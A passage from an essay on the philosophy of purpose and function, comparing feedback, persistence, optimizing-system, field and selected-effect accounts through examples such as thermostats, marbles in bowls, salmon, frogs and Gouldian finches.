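Taylor also noted that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed almost the same thesis in 1917, using the thermostat as an example. In 1914 Stevenson Smith had described many self-adjusting systems without calling any of them purposeful. So people could agree that a system used feedback and still disagree about whether to call that purpose.

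Taylor's account fits people well, but it doesn't define "desire" or "belief", so it explains little more than "mind" did in 2010. It is also unclear why a thermostat can't have a belief if beliefs can be tacit.

### Goals that don't exist

In a passage that opens *The Engineering of Purpose*, Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and controls steered the car instead of a human driver. There may be very little difference while the man is in view. But if the driver had only imagined the man, the driver would still have a purpose, even though no man would be there to send signals.

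The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed this difficulty in 1959. The 1943 paper required signals from the goal to direct behaviour, and Scheffler, as Rózsahegyi reports, asked what could be sending them. The final condition can't, because the torpedo steers before it hits the ship, and a signal from the later hit would be the backward causation that the paper was meant to avoid. The sender has to be an object that exists during the chase, such as the ship, which means that nothing can have a goal that doesn't exist.

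Tugby discusses Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse to guide the cat. A salmon whose home stream has dried up has the same problem.

Someone could answer that the signals came earlier. The salmon knew the stream when it was young, and the cat may have smelled a mouse that has since left. This answer helps with things that once existed, but not with an explorer looking for the fountain of youth, which never existed.

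Even the thermostat doesn't quite fit the requirement. When the room is at 17 degrees, the signal that bends the thermostat's metal strip comes from air at 17 degrees, and there is no air at 20 degrees to send one. The thermostat receives information only about the room's present state, and it needs something else to compare that with.

### A setting inside the controller

Kennaway's definition supplies the missing part by identifying a control system's purpose with its reference signal. In Powers's (1989) diagram of such a system, a comparator computes the difference between the reference signal and a signal from the sensors, and the system acts on that difference. In the comment on Ammann's essay, Kennaway granted that the thermostat's designer had a purpose, but argued that once the device has been made and installed, the purpose is physically present in it.

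The goal then doesn't have to exist outside the system or in the future. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has that goal even if the heater is broken. If a salmon compares the water around it with a stored smell, the smell can guide it even after its home stream has gone.

The reference value can also differ from the state in which the system settles. Take a heater whose power rises in proportion to the error, in a room that loses heat at a steady rate. If *T* is the room's temperature and *r* the reference, then

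d*T*/d*t* = *g*(*r* − *T*) − *d*

where *g* is the strength of the response and *d* is the rate at which the room would cool with the heater off. The temperature stops changing when *T* = *r* − *d*/*g*. With a reference of 20 degrees, a response of 2 per hour and a loss of 1 degree per hour, the room settles at 19.5 degrees.

Someone who only watched the thermometer might think the goal was 19.5. Since 2(20 − *T*) − 1 equals 2(19.5 − *T*), the same behaviour fits a controller that aims at 20 and falls short or one that aims at 19.5 and succeeds. An investigator could open the controller and look at the setting, or insulate the room and see whether the temperature rises toward 20. To use the insulation test, they would first have to decide that the cold is a disturbance and not part of the controller.

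However, having a setting doesn't guarantee that a machine will search. Two machines could both seek light when there is some, yet behave differently in complete darkness. The first compares the light on its left and right sides and turns toward the brighter side. In darkness the two sides match, so it detects no error and stops turning. The second is designed to keep the light at a set brightness, so in darkness it detects a large error and keeps moving.

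The setting also specifies a narrower goal than people usually have in mind. If a candle keeps a thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the thermostat will hold its own temperature at about 20 degrees while the room cools to about 15. The buyer wanted a warm room, but by Kennaway's definition the thermostat has achieved its goal. Likewise, a salmon that found a different stream with the right smell would have achieved its goal, even though we would say it had gone to the wrong stream.

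It is harder to say what the explorer's setting could be. Nobody has ever sensed the fountain of youth, so there is no earlier reading to store. The explorer needs some inner state that represents the fountain, and calling that state a reference value doesn't explain how it represents the fountain. Kennaway also describes a person's purpose as intending a state of affairs and acting to achieve it, which relies on the word "intend".

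Kennaway extends the definition to functions. A heart is for pumping blood because it is part of a control system that makes it beat faster when the body needs more oxygen. A loose rock has no such role. The definition also distinguishes pumping from the heart's thumping sound, which does nothing to supply oxygen. But many functions involve no adjustment. A skull, for example, protects the brain without changing shape when danger approaches.

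Evolution has no setting against which it compares organisms. This supports the 2010 sceptic's view that a thermostat contains something evolution lacks.

### Finding the setting

A thermostat has a dial, so its reference value is easy to find. Other controllers, such as the governor James Watt designed in 1788 to keep a steam engine at a constant speed, have no separate part for it. Two metal balls swing outward as the engine turns faster, and their movement reduces the flow of steam. When the engine slows, the balls drop and let in more steam. The governor corrects errors as well as any thermostat, and *The Engineering of Purpose* treats it as a standard case of negative feedback.

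A centrifugal governor's set speed, which is its reference value, depends on the shape of its linkage and on gravity. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the balls would rise to the same height at about two fifths of the speed needed on Earth. If a reference value can depend on gravity in this way, the marble in the bowl is again a problem for the definition, because the shape of the bowl and gravity fix the place to which the marble returns.

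The governor and the marble can be distinguished by their energy supply. In the governor, a weak movement controls a much stronger flow of steam. The marble has no second supply, and the same force that moves it also brings it back. The original distinction between active and passive behaviour was similar, but it depends on where someone draws the object's boundary. A wall thermostat controls a boiler's energy without supplying any, so by itself it is passive, like the soaring bird. If the boiler is counted as part of the system, the system is active. Asking whether a weak signal controls a stronger supply avoids this difficulty. This test allows that the hawk may have a purpose, but excludes the marble and the compass needle.

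But the Sun may pass this test. If nuclear fusion in its core speeds up, the core expands and cools, which slows fusion again. A small change in temperature controls an enormous supply of energy, and the result corrects the change. Requiring a separate setting would exclude the Sun, but also Watt's governor.

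## Purpose as reaching the same end from many starting points

The Sun and Watt's governor are awkward cases for any definition that requires a particular mechanism. Another family of definitions is based on whether a system reaches the same outcome under many different conditions, whatever its mechanism. Gerd Sommerhoff developed this idea in 1950, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite in 1953, and Ernest Nagel in 1961 and again in 1977.

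Two terms describe this pattern. A system shows plasticity if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It shows persistence if, within limits, it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. Neither definition refers to wanting or trying. Tugby illustrates both with a falcon that makes its way toward prey from wherever it starts in a field, and changes course if the prey moves or something gets in the way.

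Braithwaite counted different surroundings as different starting points, so a falcon that can hunt in woods and fields is more plastic than one that can hunt only in fields. In Sommerhoff's version, if the surroundings had been different, the behaviour would have changed in whatever way was needed to reach the same outcome.

Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes how this works. The kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both rates change when the blood becomes too watery or not watery enough. If *W* is the amount of water in the blood, then

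d*W*/d*t* = *m* − *n* + *d*

where *m* is the rate at which the muscles release water, *n* is the rate at which the kidneys remove it, and *d* is the net gain from drinking and sweating. The amount stays constant when *n* − *m* = *d*. Suppose a long drink raises *d* by 3 units a minute. The body can compensate if the kidneys remove 3 more units, or if they remove 2 more and the muscles release 1 less.

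Nagel called the effect of the drink a "primary variation", meaning a change that would take the system out of its goal state if everything else stayed the same. A system is "directively organised" if changes in its other parts then keep or restore the goal state. Some systems can compensate for a wider range of primary variations than others, so Nagel and Braithwaite both accepted that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

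An investigator can apply this test without opening the system or asking who made it. If someone pushes a simple clock's minute hand forward ten minutes, the clock stays ten minutes fast, so it isn't persistent. A torpedo is persistent because it turns back toward the ship after being knocked off course.

### The marble and the heater

The trouble is that a marble in a bowl also passes. Suppose the bowl is full of thick syrup. Near the bottom, the force pulling the marble back grows in proportion to its distance from the lowest point, and the syrup keeps its speed in proportion to the force. Now take the earlier room, whose heater responds in proportion to the error. Both obey

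d*x*/d*t* = −*k*(*x* − *x*\*)

where *x* is the marble's position or the room's temperature, *x*\* is the value at which it settles, and *k* measures how quickly it gets there. The solution is

*x*(*t*) − *x*\* = (*x*(0) − *x*\*)e^(−*kt*)

Let *k* be 0.1 per minute. The marble starts 5 centimetres from the bottom, and the room starts 5 degrees below the temperature it settles at.

| Minutes | Marble's distance from the bottom (centimetres) | Room's distance from its settled temperature (degrees) |
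|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The marble and the room also respond alike to disturbances. Suppose that after ten minutes someone pushes the marble 2 centimetres outward and lets in enough cold air to cool the room by 2 degrees. The marble is then 3.84 centimetres from the centre of the bowl, and the room is 3.84 degrees below its setting. Ten minutes later, both gaps have shrunk to 1.41. A slight tilt of the bowl makes the marble settle to one side, just as a steady heat loss makes the room settle below its setting.

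Someone who saw only these numbers couldn't tell which came from the bowl. Plasticity and persistence depend only on such numbers, so either both systems have both properties or neither does.

In a passage that Bedau quotes, Nagel admitted that without a further condition the label "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and so be superfluous. This is an exaggeration, because the clock fails the test. But a hanging lamp that settles after a gust of wind passes it, and so does a cup of tea that cools to room temperature.

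Since goal-directedness comes in degrees, we could say the marble has a little of it and the torpedo has much more. The marble can reach the bottom of the bowl from different starting points, but a wall across the bowl would stop it. This is a reasonable reply, and a Martian could apply it.

Bedau also objects that a faulty system would count as aiming at the wrong goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees whose sensor reads 5 degrees too high will hold the room at 15, with as much plasticity and persistence as a working one. If a system's goal is whatever state it returns to, this thermostat's goal is 15 degrees and it is working correctly.

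### Must the variables be independent?

To exclude the marble, Nagel added a condition called orthogonality, which he adapted from Sommerhoff. It requires the variables that control a goal-directed system to be independent, so that at any given moment the value of one is compatible, within limits, with any values of the others. The marble seems to fail this condition because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back.

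It is less clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries six versions of the condition and finds a problem with each.

| Version of the condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath |
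| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | It excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and muscles respond separately to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | It excludes the blood system, because the response has to match the disturbance |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself produces | It admits the marble, because a broken bowl no longer pulls the marble back |
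| The link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | It admits a pendulum with enough needless machinery attached |

The fifth version was Nagel's own later one, and the governor example shows its appeal. Without a connection to the engine, the governor's arms can be at any spread while the engine runs at any speed. Only the connection makes one depend on the other. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble and the bowl.

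Simple algebra supports Bedau. Let *x* be the distance from the settled state. The force on the marble is *F* = *sx*, where *s* depends on the marble's weight and the steepness of the bowl, and the heater's response is *P* = *gx*, where *g* is its strength. If only *x* can vary, it determines both *F* and *P*, so both systems fail the condition. If *s* and *g* can vary too, someone can flatten the bowl, which makes *s* zero, or cut the heater's wire, which makes *g* zero, so both systems pass. The condition therefore separates the two systems only if we let *g* vary but keep *s* fixed.

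Nagel appealed to laws of nature to justify treating the cases differently. No known law links the spread of a governor's arms to the speed of an engine that isn't connected to it. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, points out that this makes independence relative to current scientific knowledge, a consequence Nagel was willing to accept. We could instead define independence by the true laws, known or not, but no law of nature requires the bowl to be curved, either.

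In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel noted that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

The earlier test of whether a weak signal controls a stronger supply of energy separates the wire from the bowl. But if we use that test to decide which variations to allow, we are using it in place of orthogonality, which was meant to decide this.

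Bedau suggests that the marble's movement is not purposeful because it has no value. If an animal's organ of balance were a marble-like body in a bowl-like cup, the body would move just as the marble does, but its movement would benefit the animal and would have a function. It is less clear that the body would have a goal, and some goals bring no benefit, as when a cat hunts a poisoned mouse. Bedau also needs to say what makes something good for a thing. A plant and the whirlpool in a draining bath both need water to continue, but Bedau holds that only the plant has interests, and leaves the explanation to a theory of value.

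### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a similar definition of an "optimizing system". Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way.

A ball in a valley counts as purposeful under this definition. Its target is the bottom, and its basin includes every position from which it would roll there. If someone kicks it partway up the slope, it rolls down again.

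People building a house qualify too. Flint imagines sealing them in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to finish the job. The basin contains the many arrangements of materials and living builders that would lead to a finished house, and the target contains the far fewer arrangements that include a house matching the blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. One person working alone would do the same, but more slowly.

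A satellite doesn't qualify if the proposed target is its present orbit, because it doesn't return to that orbit after a push. Billiard balls rolling around a table don't qualify either, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

The builder can overcome more disturbance than the ball can. A fence halfway down the slope stops the ball, but the builder can walk around it. Flint also asks whether a tiny physical change could give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in a robot's memory might make the robot carry a ball to the top of the valley instead of the bottom, but no comparable change to the ball would make it roll uphill.

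Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature at which the room settles, and moving a bowl a little to one side changes where a marble in it settles. Anyone who uses this test to separate the thermostat from the marble would have to explain why turning the dial counts as changing the system's target while moving the bowl doesn't.

Flint was defining optimization, not purpose, and counted a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. The ball in the valley is therefore a problem only for someone who wants to use Flint's definition to define purpose.

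One critic objected that an optimizing system is just a system with an attractor, a concept mathematicians already had. Flint had acknowledged the connection. The critic added that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point. For example, after the push at ten minutes, the marble moves exactly as if it had started 3.84 centimetres from the bottom.

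Using "purpose" as another name for an attractor does no harm in itself, but it makes every physical attractor count as purposeful. A metal bar that is hot at one end would count, because it tends toward an even temperature. Flint agreed that a galaxy collapsing into a central black hole would also qualify. The critic thought that agents also learn, because an agent can steer many kinds of surroundings toward an outcome without knowing in advance which kind it is in. Requiring learning would exclude the marble and the black hole, but also the thermostat.

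Flint's definition also doesn't specify how small the target has to be. Suppose the marble's basin is a disc with a radius of 10 centimetres. A central target with a radius of 1 centimetre covers 1 per cent of the basin, one with a radius of 5 centimetres covers 25 per cent, and one with a radius of 9.9 centimetres covers 98 per cent. The marble rolls to the bottom in every case. The proportion can also change if we describe the system with different variables.

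This affected a disagreement over how strong an optimizing system the universe is, which tends toward maximum disorder. Flint called it at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all its possible states are already close to maximum disorder. Another reader replied that a system that gets nearly everything into its target set should count as a strong one.

Some goals have no set of target states. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible would prefer to go faster, whatever speed they have reached. Flint conceded this, but was reluctant to replace the target set with a ranking of states, because almost any change moves a system up some ranking.

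### Fields around the goal-directed thing

None of this explains why a system keeps returning to its course. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock think the explanation lies outside the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their field theory holds that a goal-directed system is inside a larger "upper-level field" that directs its behaviour without determining every detail. In a developing embryo, for example, the activity of certain genes varies gradually across regions, and this gradient directs the cells within it.

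If oxygen in a pond becomes more concentrated toward the surface, for example, the gradient surrounds a bacterium living there. The gradient can direct the bacterium wherever it starts, which accounts for plasticity, and wherever a current carries it, which accounts for persistence. Neither explanation requires backward causation.

But to explain which way a bacterium is trying to go, we have to refer to something about the bacterium as well as the gradient. Some bacteria need oxygen, and others avoid it because it harms them. In the same pond, the two kinds will swim in opposite directions along the same oxygen gradient.

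McShea and Babcock mean their theory to cover non-living systems as well. Most of the large-scale evolutionary trends that biologists have proposed, such as the increase in body size, would also count as goal-directed under the theory.

García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that the theory treats too many physical processes as teleological. It does not distinguish "terminal" processes, which run toward increasing disorder, from "targeted" ones, which use those same tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, give everyday examples of terminal processes: a thrown object falls to the ground, sugar spreads evenly through tea, and frozen food thaws and warms to room temperature.

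This distinction separates the marble from the heater, although the same equation describes both. The marble can stay at the bottom without any supply of energy. If it is 5 degrees outside, the heater has to keep burning fuel to hold a room at 20, and the room cools to 5 when the fuel runs out. An investigator could therefore tell the two systems apart by measuring the energy they use.

However, the Sun also stays far from equilibrium by using up fuel. García-Valdecasas requires more, arguing that living systems produce their own sources of guidance and use them to maintain their own organisation. A thermostat doesn't do that, so the full requirement would exclude both it and the marble.

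Defenders of field theory accept that it is permissive, but think finding a structure that all goal-directed systems share outweighs this drawback. The structure may well be real, but if sugar spreading through tea has it too, we still need to know what a salmon has that the sugar lacks.

### Which goal is it?

Okasha concludes that no definition of this type can simultaneously exclude the marble, single out one goal, and allow for goals that a system never reaches, such as a salmon's goal of reaching a stream that has dried up. In his view, the basic problem is that many goals fit the same behaviour.

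Scheffler's cat, waiting at an empty mousehole, shows how hard it is to single out a goal. The cat would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one down, and nothing in its crouching so far shows which it is waiting for. A consistent pattern can also mislead. In an example that Tugby takes from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, a bird of prey always attacks badly and wounds its prey instead of killing it, so the results alone would suggest that wounding is its goal.

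An obvious repair is to define the goal by what would happen in other circumstances, so that the cat was after a mouse if it would have caught one had one appeared. Tugby describes a case in which this gives the wrong answer. Suppose the cat was waiting for a mouse, but its owner would have brought out some salmon just as the mouse appeared, and the cat would have gone to eat that instead. The cat would not have caught the mouse, so the definition wrongly implies that it wasn't after one.

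We could add "unless something interferes", but then we have to say what counts as interference, and we can't list every possible case. If interference means anything that stops the mouse from being caught, the condition becomes empty, since even a stone beside the hole would catch the mouse unless something prevented it.

Experiments can still narrow down the possibilities, as they did for Wright's plankton. So plasticity and persistence are useful evidence of a goal, but showing them need not be the same as having one, just as a fever is evidence of an infection but not the infection itself.

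Nagel objected to Mayr's account because people judge whether something has a goal by watching it, not by inspecting a program inside it. Okasha replies with a similar point, that how we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed.

Human actions also fit the pattern poorly. Someone who takes up the piano and quits after a week had a goal but barely persisted in pursuing it. Okasha thinks we count human actions as goal-directed because mental representations cause them, not because they resemble the body's control of its temperature. Okasha argues that if goal-directed processes do form a natural kind, they must share something internal.

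## Purpose as the effect a thing was selected for

A skull protects the brain without correcting errors or returning to a set state, so definitions based on feedback or persistence can't explain what it is for. Larry Wright, whose plankton example separated a movement's function from its goal, looked to the past instead. In 1973 he proposed that the function of a thing X is Z when two conditions hold:

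1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z results from X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both result from the heart's being there, but only pumping explains why people have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. Wright also required that a function be a result of the thing's being there. Oxygen is in the blood because it combines with haemoglobin, but combining is how it gets there, not a result of its being there. Wright took oxygen's function in the blood to be producing energy, which both explains why it is there and results from its being there.

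The first condition sounds like backward causation, since a heart has to form before it can pump. Allen, Bekoff and Lauder avoid this in *Nature's Purposes* by distinguishing a particular heart from hearts in general. An embryo's heart forms because earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept the embryo's ancestors alive long enough to have offspring, so every cause comes before its effect.

### The leaking hose and the stick

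In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample. A scientist builds a laser and connects it to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, which the scientist notices, but he breathes in the gas and passes out before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have fixed it. The release of gas is also a result of the leak. Both of Wright's conditions therefore hold, but nobody thinks the leak is for releasing gas.

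Bedau discusses a stick that floats down a stream and catches against a rock, where the backwash it creates pins it. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick's being there. So by Wright's conditions, the stick would have the function of creating backwash.

In both cases an accident produces something that keeps itself in place. Bedau answered, as he did with the marble, that a function must also do some good. Other philosophers kept Wright's idea but required a particular kind of history.

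### Narrowing the history to natural selection

Karen Neander, in a thesis of 1983, and Ruth Millikan, in a book of 1984, identified a trait's function with a selected effect, meaning an effect that explains, through past natural selection, why the trait exists now. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* (2022), combine the main versions of this theory into one definition. Applied to a zebra's stripes, which seem to deter biting flies, it has four conditions:

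1. Some ancestral zebras had stripes and others did not.
2. Stripes made flies less likely to bite the zebras that had them.
3. Because flies bit them less, those zebras had more offspring than they would have had without stripes.
4. This advantage affects how common stripes are today.

The leak and the stick don't meet these conditions because neither is a copy of earlier leaks or sticks that reproduced better than their rivals. The marble, the river, the Sun and evolution as a whole fail for the same reason. Watt's governor has no selected effect of this kind either, but it has a derived purpose.

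Zebra stripes entertain tourists on safari, and a male fairy wren's blue feathers attract wildlife photographers as well as mates. Entertaining tourists and attracting photographers are side effects, because they played no part in the spread of the stripes or feathers. When Garson (2019), in *The Strangeness of Functions*, asked biologists what a function is, they often answered that it is just what a trait does, a definition that doesn't exclude such side effects. Similarly, Grim (1977) notes in *Further Notes on Functions* that a stuffed moose head can function as a hat rack, although holding hats isn't its function.

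The theory also allows for malfunction. Justin Garson compares having a function to being someone's sibling, since both depend on the past and not on present abilities. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that pumped. Something can even have a function that it usually fails to perform. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilisation is still their function because every animal that produces them descends from the few that did.

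Paul Davies objected that selection can't explain how a heart malfunctions if biologists define a heart as something that pumps, because a thing that can't pump would then not be a heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers by identifying organs partly by their structure.

### An animal without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance rearranging its particles into an exact copy of a man. A cat could be duplicated the same way. Its heart would pump and it would stalk birds, but it would have no ancestors, so its organs would have no selected effects and its heart could never malfunction.

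Defenders of the theory can accept this and compare the duplicate to a perfectly forged banknote. But a banknote's history matters because people have agreed that it should. The duplicate's heart keeps the animal alive whatever anyone has agreed, and a vet would treat a leaking valve the same way in either cat.

Others dismiss the case as too fantastic to matter, so Nguyen's *A Functional Naturalism* describes one that could happen, in which chemists assemble a living cell called Eve from non-living molecules. One part of Eve takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair, and Eve would die without it. Eve has no ancestors, so natural selection can't have given this part a function.

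Nguyen adds Steve to address the objection that the chemists gave the part a purpose by intending it to do this job. Steve is an exact copy of Eve, built by a chemist who, after a blow to the head, thinks that this part stores genetic information. The part still keeps Steve alive, although its maker didn't intend it to.

This shows that a part can keep a living thing alive without a history of selection or a designer's intention. A defender of the selection theory can still deny that keeping something alive is the same as having a function. It is harder to deny that the duplicate cat has goals. If it goes round a fence to reach a bird and turns when the bird moves, it is trying to catch the bird, even if it came into existence that morning. So a theory that explains functions by past selection doesn't automatically explain goals.

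### What Harvey knew

The physician William Harvey wrote in the seventeenth century that the heart's chief function was to pump blood around the body. Darwin published his theory of natural selection more than two hundred years later, so if Harvey knew what hearts were for, he can't have meant that selection had favoured them for pumping.

Millikan notes that many earlier writers tried to analyse what people mean by functional language. She rejects that task and wants to find out what functions are. Harvey could recognise a function without knowing what makes something a function, just as people could recognise water before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. Neander, by contrast, does analyse a concept, but it is the concept that modern biologists use, so Harvey's beliefs don't matter to her analysis.

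The comparison with water shows that Harvey's ignorance of natural selection doesn't refute the theory, but it leaves open what he discovered. His evidence came from the bodies of animals, not from their ancestry, and would have been the same for an animal without ancestors. He may have discovered a selected effect without knowing it, or he may have discovered only what the heart contributes to the body, and a function could be a contribution of that kind.

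### Flies, food or small dark things

A frog snaps at passing flies, but it will also snap at a small pellet thrown past it. Where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things within reach were flies, and flies were food. So when snapping helped an ancestral frog, its catch was usually a fly, food and a small dark moving thing all at once. Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection favoured snapping for catching flies, food or small dark moving things.

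The purpose of a frog's snapping response determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that swallows a pellet has failed if the response is for catching food, but has succeeded if it is for catching small dark moving things. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which purpose is correct, because a frog's survival depends on how many flies it eats, not on how we describe them.

Asking which property caused the selection narrows the choice of purpose a little. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy in which balls fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, until only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects balls for being small, not for being green, since painting them another color wouldn't change which ones reach the bottom. Similarly, an equally nourishing beetle would have helped the frog as much as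 a fly did, so it didn't matter that the prey was a fly.

That still leaves two answers, because the prey's size, colour and movement triggered the frog's tongue, while its nourishment made the catch useful. Millikan's answer is food, and Neander's is small dark moving things, because those are what the frog's visual system can detect.

Millikan and Neander could agree about everything that happened to every frog and still disagree about function. Perhaps the eye's function is to detect small dark moving things, and the function of the whole response is to feed the frog. If so, when a frog swallows a pellet, its eye has worked properly but the response has failed.

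Stripes also have a chain of useful effects. They stop flies from landing, which prevents bites, which may prevent disease, and each effect helped stripes to spread. Which effect we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention, as with Wright's plankton.

### How recent, and how much?

Feathers may first have spread because they helped animals attract mates. Later they kept animals warm, and later still helped them fly. If a trait's function is whatever first made it spread, flight isn't a function of feathers. In the 1990s Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths proposed counting only recent selection, which also avoids giving functions to traits that have long been useless.

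Nobody can say exactly how many generations count as recent, so the cutoff is a chosen point on a continuum, like the age of adulthood. The choice matters for a trait whose use is changing, but not for the heart, since selection has favoured hearts for pumping throughout their history.

How much selection a function requires is also unclear. In a small population, a trait can spread mostly by luck, with only slight help from one of its effects. Kingsbury holds that any degree of selection is enough to give a trait a function, while John Matthewson has suggested that functions come in degrees. Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, add design as a stricter category. They say that scratching fleas is one function of a dog's paws, but that the paws aren't designed for it unless selection has modified them for scratching.

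### Stones on a beach

The brain keeps some connections between nerve cells and loses others, but nerve cells don't have offspring. Garson argues that it is therefore arbitrary to require reproduction for an effect to count as a purpose. A baby might learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one, and keep using the piercing cry. The cry's effect explains why it lasted and the quiet one didn't, much as deterring flies explains why zebras have stripes.

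Garson counts an effect of a trait as a function if it caused the trait to reproduce more than the alternatives (differential reproduction) or to last longer than them (differential retention). A habit can therefore have a function even if no ancestor had it. One thing can also have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make people pursue food and sex, but in an addict it may acquire the function of making the person pursue cocaine instead. Garson accepts this, and points out that natural selection can also favour a trait in individuals while selecting against it in groups.

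Stones on a beach pose a problem for Garson's definition. Waves wear away soft stones faster than hard ones, so eventually only the hard stones are left, and they are there because they are hard. By the definition, their hardness would seem to have the function of resisting erosion. But when a hard stone does wear away, nobody thinks it has malfunctioned.

Garson first replied that selection happens only in a population, where members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that scattered stones don't affect each other in this way. Neander pointed out that stones in a pile do, because they grind against each other. Garson then required each member to affect many others, not just its neighbours. Critics responded that stones can meet this requirement too, in a rockfall or in a machine that polishes them by tumbling them together.

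Peter Schulte suggested that the stones lack competition. When two mice run for the same pellet of food, the faster mouse gains by depriving the slower one, but a hard stone gains nothing by grinding down a soft one. Garson's revised definition adapts this idea by requiring the members of a population to use common resources and, in doing so, to affect one another's ability to use them. Stones don't use resources, so they don't form a population, and their hardness has no function.

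Bourrat (2021) objected that Garson had chosen one of several meanings of "population" that biologists use. Garson replies that animals affect each other's access to water regardless of who studies them, whereas which animals count as "the wolves of Idaho" depends on where someone draws a boundary. He admits that the amount of interaction a population needs is vague, but compares this to the vagueness of "bald".

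A Martian could apply Garson's revised definition, but it may exclude too much. The biologist Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Lewontin counted this as natural selection, but under Garson's definition the two strains aren't a population, so whatever makes one multiply faster has no function.

The definition may also include too much. Bedau argued that clay crystals could undergo natural selection, but a crystal that fails to split isn't malfunctioning. If the crystals grew by using up the same dissolved minerals, they would seem to meet Garson's condition.

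Bourrat also asked why we shouldn't just accept that stones have functions. Garson answers that biologists don't attribute functions to stones, and that a good definition should broadly fit their usage. Usage is a reasonable way to identify what needs defining. But if Garson adjusts the definition until it excludes stones, the fact that it excludes them isn't evidence that it's correct.

### Cummins and the choice of a capacity

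In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed that a function is a contribution that a part makes to some capacity of a larger system, where the investigator chooses which capacity to analyse. His account doesn't try to explain why the part is there. Producing lift is a function of a pigeon's wings relative to its capacity to fly. Pumping is a function of the heart relative to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. Thumping could also be a function of the heart, relative to the body's capacity to be diagnosed by a doctor with a stethoscope.

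Cummins therefore openly accepts that functions are relative to interests. As with the electrical circuit, though, choosing the question doesn't decide the answer.

On this account, the duplicate cat's heart has a function from its first beat, and Harvey could have discovered the heart's function without knowing anything about its past. The account also suits biologists who study fossils. In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder contrast it with the selected-effect theory and argue that palaeontologists usually can't find out which selection pressures acted on extinct animals. Palaeontologists can still work out from a bone's shape what it could do.

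However, nearly everything has some function in this sense. A tumour has a function relative to the body's capacity to die, and a sandbank has one relative to a river's capacity to change course. Cummins replied that an analysis is interesting only if the parts do much simpler things than the whole. This condition gives biologists a reason to study hearts instead of sandbanks, but it doesn't make the heart's contribution a purpose.

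Allen and Bekoff think biology needs both kinds of function. An engineer can explain how a watch keeps time without explaining why anyone made it, and biologists ask both how hearts work and why animals have them. If we accept both kinds of function, the selected-effect theory remains the candidate for explaining what a heart is *for*.

### The dispute of 2022

The main argument for preferring the selected-effect theory was that a selected effect explains why a trait exists, but Christie and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain this in many ordinary cases.

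One example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, which can have a red or black head. Red-headed birds are more aggressive and drive black-headed birds away from nesting holes. But they also fight each other, and when they are common, the fighting leaves them less time and energy to raise young.

A simple model shows what happens. Two birds meet over something worth *V*. An aggressive bird takes all of it from a peaceful one, and two peaceful birds share it. If two aggressive birds meet, they fight, and each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average, where *C* is the cost of fighting. If a fraction *p* of the birds are aggressive, the average payoffs are

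aggressive: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

peaceful: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

These are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. If *V* is 2 and *C* is 8, for example, the balance is at a quarter.

| Share of aggressive birds | Aggressive bird's average payoff | Peaceful bird's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Aggression spreads when it is rare and declines when it is common. In the wild there is about one red-headed finch for every three black-headed ones.

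The selected effect of the red-headed birds' aggression is winning nesting holes. But this doesn't explain why only a quarter of the birds are aggressive, or why both types persist. Christie and colleagues say the theory is based on the occasions when a trait did better than its rivals, although the occasions when it did worse can matter just as much.

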